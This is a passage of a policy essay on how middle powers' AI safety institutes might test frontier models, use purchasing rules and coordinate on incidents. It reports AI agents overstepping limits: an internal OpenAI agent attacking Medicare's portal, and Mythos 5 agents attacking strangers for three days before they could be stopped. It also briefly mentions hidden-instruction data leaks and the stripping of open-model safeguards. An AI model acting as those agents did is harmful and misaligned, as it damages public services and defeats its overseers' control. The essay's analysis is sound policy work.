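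This estimate is crude. It would understate the danger of a model that improved on the trend as suddenly as Mythos Preview did, which is when accuracy would matter most. An institute can also learn little from open models about a particular closed model's behaviour or safeguards, which depend on how its developer trained and protected it. When AISI studied the July 2026 attacks, it found large differences even among closed models that had faced the same situation.

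For some local decisions, the open model is more important to test. A criminal can download it and remove its safeguards, so its full capability is available to anyone with enough computing power. A bank or hospital in Brisbane needs to know whether it could withstand an attack using that model today. An institute can also use the lag as a warning, because the capabilities AISI reports in the best closed models in December may be freely available by the following summer.

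### Languages, sectors and infrastructure

A small institute is most likely to discover something new on subjects it knows better than the developer, such as local languages. In late 2024 Singapore's technology regulator recruited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. More than two-thirds of the successful attempts were in regional languages and the rest were in English. Those shares also depend on how many attempts people made in each language, so they don't prove that the models were more biased in regional languages. But an American team without Thai or Tamil speakers would have found it hard to recognise many of the answers as offensive.

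Sector knowledge works in a similar way. Japan's institute has groups working on healthcare and robotics, where Japanese companies have long experience. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* goes further and calls for the country to build specialised models for bushfires, health and the Great Barrier Reef. It appeared a month after the US export ban had cut Australian researchers off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such models could keep some services running if a ban returned, and building them would train local experts, though Australia would not learn from them how dangerous the American models were.

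Governments also hold records that developers do not. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records. The agency's staff then searched their own server logs to check whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI had reported. This is one of the few cases in which a country without a frontier developer could check a developer's account against its own evidence. A safety institute that helped hospitals and power companies keep good logs, and learned to recognise an AI agent's activity in them, would have expertise that AISI and the developers might want.

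The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes another speciality for Australia, verifying whether countries keep their promises about AI. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent, as Australia has no nuclear weapons but hosts about 20 of the stations that monitor the global ban on nuclear tests. The weakness in the comparison is that Australia can detect the vibrations from an underground explosion without anyone's permission, whereas an inspector would normally need permission to see what was happening in a Californian data centre.

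### Purchasing rules

A government can make testing a condition of buying AI without passing a new law. Japan's Digital Agency issued guidelines on generative AI for ministries in May 2025, before the stricter supplier checks of 2026. Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, and officials work through a checklist with the supplier before they buy. A company that refuses to answer loses the sale. Officials take riskier uses to a panel of expert advisers.

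Checklists mostly record what suppliers say about their own products. Japan's institute could make them more demanding by writing tests for the most important items, such as whether a system leaks personal data when a document contains hidden instructions. Staff could run these tests through an ordinary customer account. For more serious uses, the contract could require the supplier to give the institute a version without safeguards, or a set number of days to test each major update.

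One government's purchases may be too small to persuade a large developer. Brookings points out that public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and suggests that Europe, Japan and Korea commit part of their purchasing to one another's AI suppliers. Most of that spending has nothing to do with AI, so the figure overstates Europe's influence. It would be simpler for several governments to require the same safety test. A developer would take the test once for all of them, and would lose several customers if it refused. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so a test for every bidder would be easier to defend than a preference for local ones.

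Such a condition would also be compatible with the Australian memorandum, which promises Anthropic no special treatment. But purchasing rules cover only what a company wants to sell to government. They would not have covered the OpenAI agent that attacked Medicare's portal, because OpenAI was not selling it to anyone.

### Should middle powers try to influence frontier developers?

*How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, by Anton Leicht, argues that countries outside the US and China cannot steer how developers build frontier models. Leicht thinks foreign rules influenced American technology companies mainly when few senior politicians were paying attention. AI now gets too much political attention for that, and a developer that finds a European rule burdensome can ask the US government to intervene. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is well designed,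 but doubts Europe could enforce it once it became costly to a developer.

Leicht also thinks the attempt is harmful. Campaigners who want their country to use its influence for the good of the world lose standing with governments worried about their own interests. In the United States, opponents can dismiss AI safety as a European import. He would rather safety advocates helped middle powers with deployment, meaning how AI spreads through their economies and how well they withstand misuse. Criminals may attack the rich countries whose governments are least prepared, and a country whose workers lose income to American AI companies cannot easily tax those companies to compensate them.

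His warning about credibility is aimed at campaigners for laws and treaties, and applies less well to technical institutes. For three years, AISI has tried to influence how developers build their safeguards by finding faults that the companies wanted to fix. It has had no power to punish them, and Chaney said the developers she had met respected it greatly. But Leicht's account of American power fits the events of 2026 well. No small institute had any visible influence on the June export ban or the September request, and even Britain could not prevent them.

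The Medicare breach is harder for Leicht to explain. It harmed an Australian public body, but it came from an internal model that OpenAI had not deployed anywhere, so rules about how Australians use AI would not have prevented it. A better-protected portal might have, which supports his advice on preparing for misuse. But only someone with influence over OpenAI could have made the company contain the agent or report the breach sooner. Australia's planned law is meant to provide that influence, and will show whether Washington objects as Leicht expects.

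Researchers also disagree about whether one country's rules change a model everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph that a developer can sell the same model worldwide and give European customers more documents. Privacy law was different, because companies that had rebuilt their data systems for Europe had little reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. Iradukunda, by contrast, argued in 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost so much that the companies that signed the Code would follow it everywhere. This suggests that a small country should ask for changes to the model where possible, since a report written only for Australia may inform Australians but will not make the model safer.

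### Building a model together

Leicht has also estimated the cost of a much more ambitious plan, in which a group of allied democracies would build a competitive frontier model. In a June 2026 podcast interview with Tom Reed, he said they could do it for about $500 billion over four years, and he expected the price to rise by about $100 billion with every six months of delay. That averages $125 billion a year before any delay, more than 20,000 times the budget of Australia's institute.

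He thinks the allies could afford it but probably won't do it. They would need roughly three million advanced chips, which American companies design, and at first they would probably also need American AI agents to write much of the code. The US government could withhold both, or retaliate over trade or defence. Treasuries would also struggle to justify the spending without a clear plan for selling the model. He still regards it as the only reliable protection for a country that believes frontier models will matter enormously, since every other strategy partly assumes that they won't. For now, he would prefer allies to supply things the American AI industry needs, such as manufacturing equipment and data centres, so that each side depends on the other.

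*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey of Uppsala University, makes a stronger case for a shared model. They argue that a country with access to Mythos still has no say in how Anthropic trains or controls it, or in how fast Anthropic develops the next one, while a partnership of mid-sized countries could make those decisions for its own model. They think the countries could train it without putting all the chips in one place, because newer methods let distant data centres share the work. They acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising of these methods at the largest scale, and that Europe has only about a tenth of America's computing power for AI.

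Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are right that access did not make Mythos 5 safe. AISI had access to the model but still could not stop it from attacking strangers until the model's agents had been active for three days. But a European model would not have made Mythos 5 safer either, and Europeans would still be exposed to whatever American and Chinese companies released. They also accept that a partnership would not automatically put safety first. Its members would both own the developer and test its models, the same conflict of interest that weakened Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima.

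Brookings proposes an option between a small institute and a frontier laboratory. It argues that no middle power can match the US or China in every part of AI, so each should keep enough capability in a few areas to have a choice of suppliers and some bargaining power. It favours industrial AI, such as robots and control systems for hospitals and power grids, and includes testing among the things countries could pool. This would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that the available European programmes offer only tens of billions.

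The small institutes provide modest support for this approach. Singapore has led international work on testing in different languages on about A$11 million a year, without needing a frontier model or Washington's approval. Brookings draws a lesson from Airbus and Gaia-X, a plan for European cloud computing. Airbus succeeded with a company responsible for delivery and governments that placed firm orders, while Gaia-X produced years of standards work but no serious rival to the American companies. The network's exercises resemble Airbus in that particular institutes lead each one and have to finish it, but no government has yet promised to act on the results.

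### Acting together

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) presents middle powers with a choice between aligning with a superpower and coordinating with one another. Alignment may bring investment and better access, but it does not guarantee access in a crisis. The June ban later supported this point. It applied to citizens of every country except the United States, including Japan and Korea, even though both had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains.

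Chatham House proposes preparing the institutes' network to respond to emergencies by sharing information about threats and supporting cross-border rapid response teams. It also thinks countries negotiating together could appeal to developers' interest in keeping their customers' trust and avoiding widespread disruption. These proposals seem more achievable than a shared frontier model, because the network already exists and its members have worked together. But the members joined to improve measurement methods, and some may not want the network to take positions on American companies.

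Washington may also object. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August on a draft US State Department letter telling recipients that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and it was not clear whether the department would send the letter. But the wording was broad enough to worry countries that want to cooperate without either superpower. The US is unlikely to object to a network that only shares test methods, but it might object to one that bargained over access to American models.

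Small institutes could start by sharing warnings of incidents, which requires neither early access to models nor a new treaty. An institute that learned of an attack by an AI agent could tell the others what to look for in their own countries' logs. Each institute would need to hear promptly about incidents in its own country, but Australia's was not told promptly about the breach there in September. The Australian government has since accepted the recommendations of a review of the breach, which include considering deadlines for companies to report such incidents. Without waiting for the new law, the government could set a deadline for its own agencies to tell the institute.
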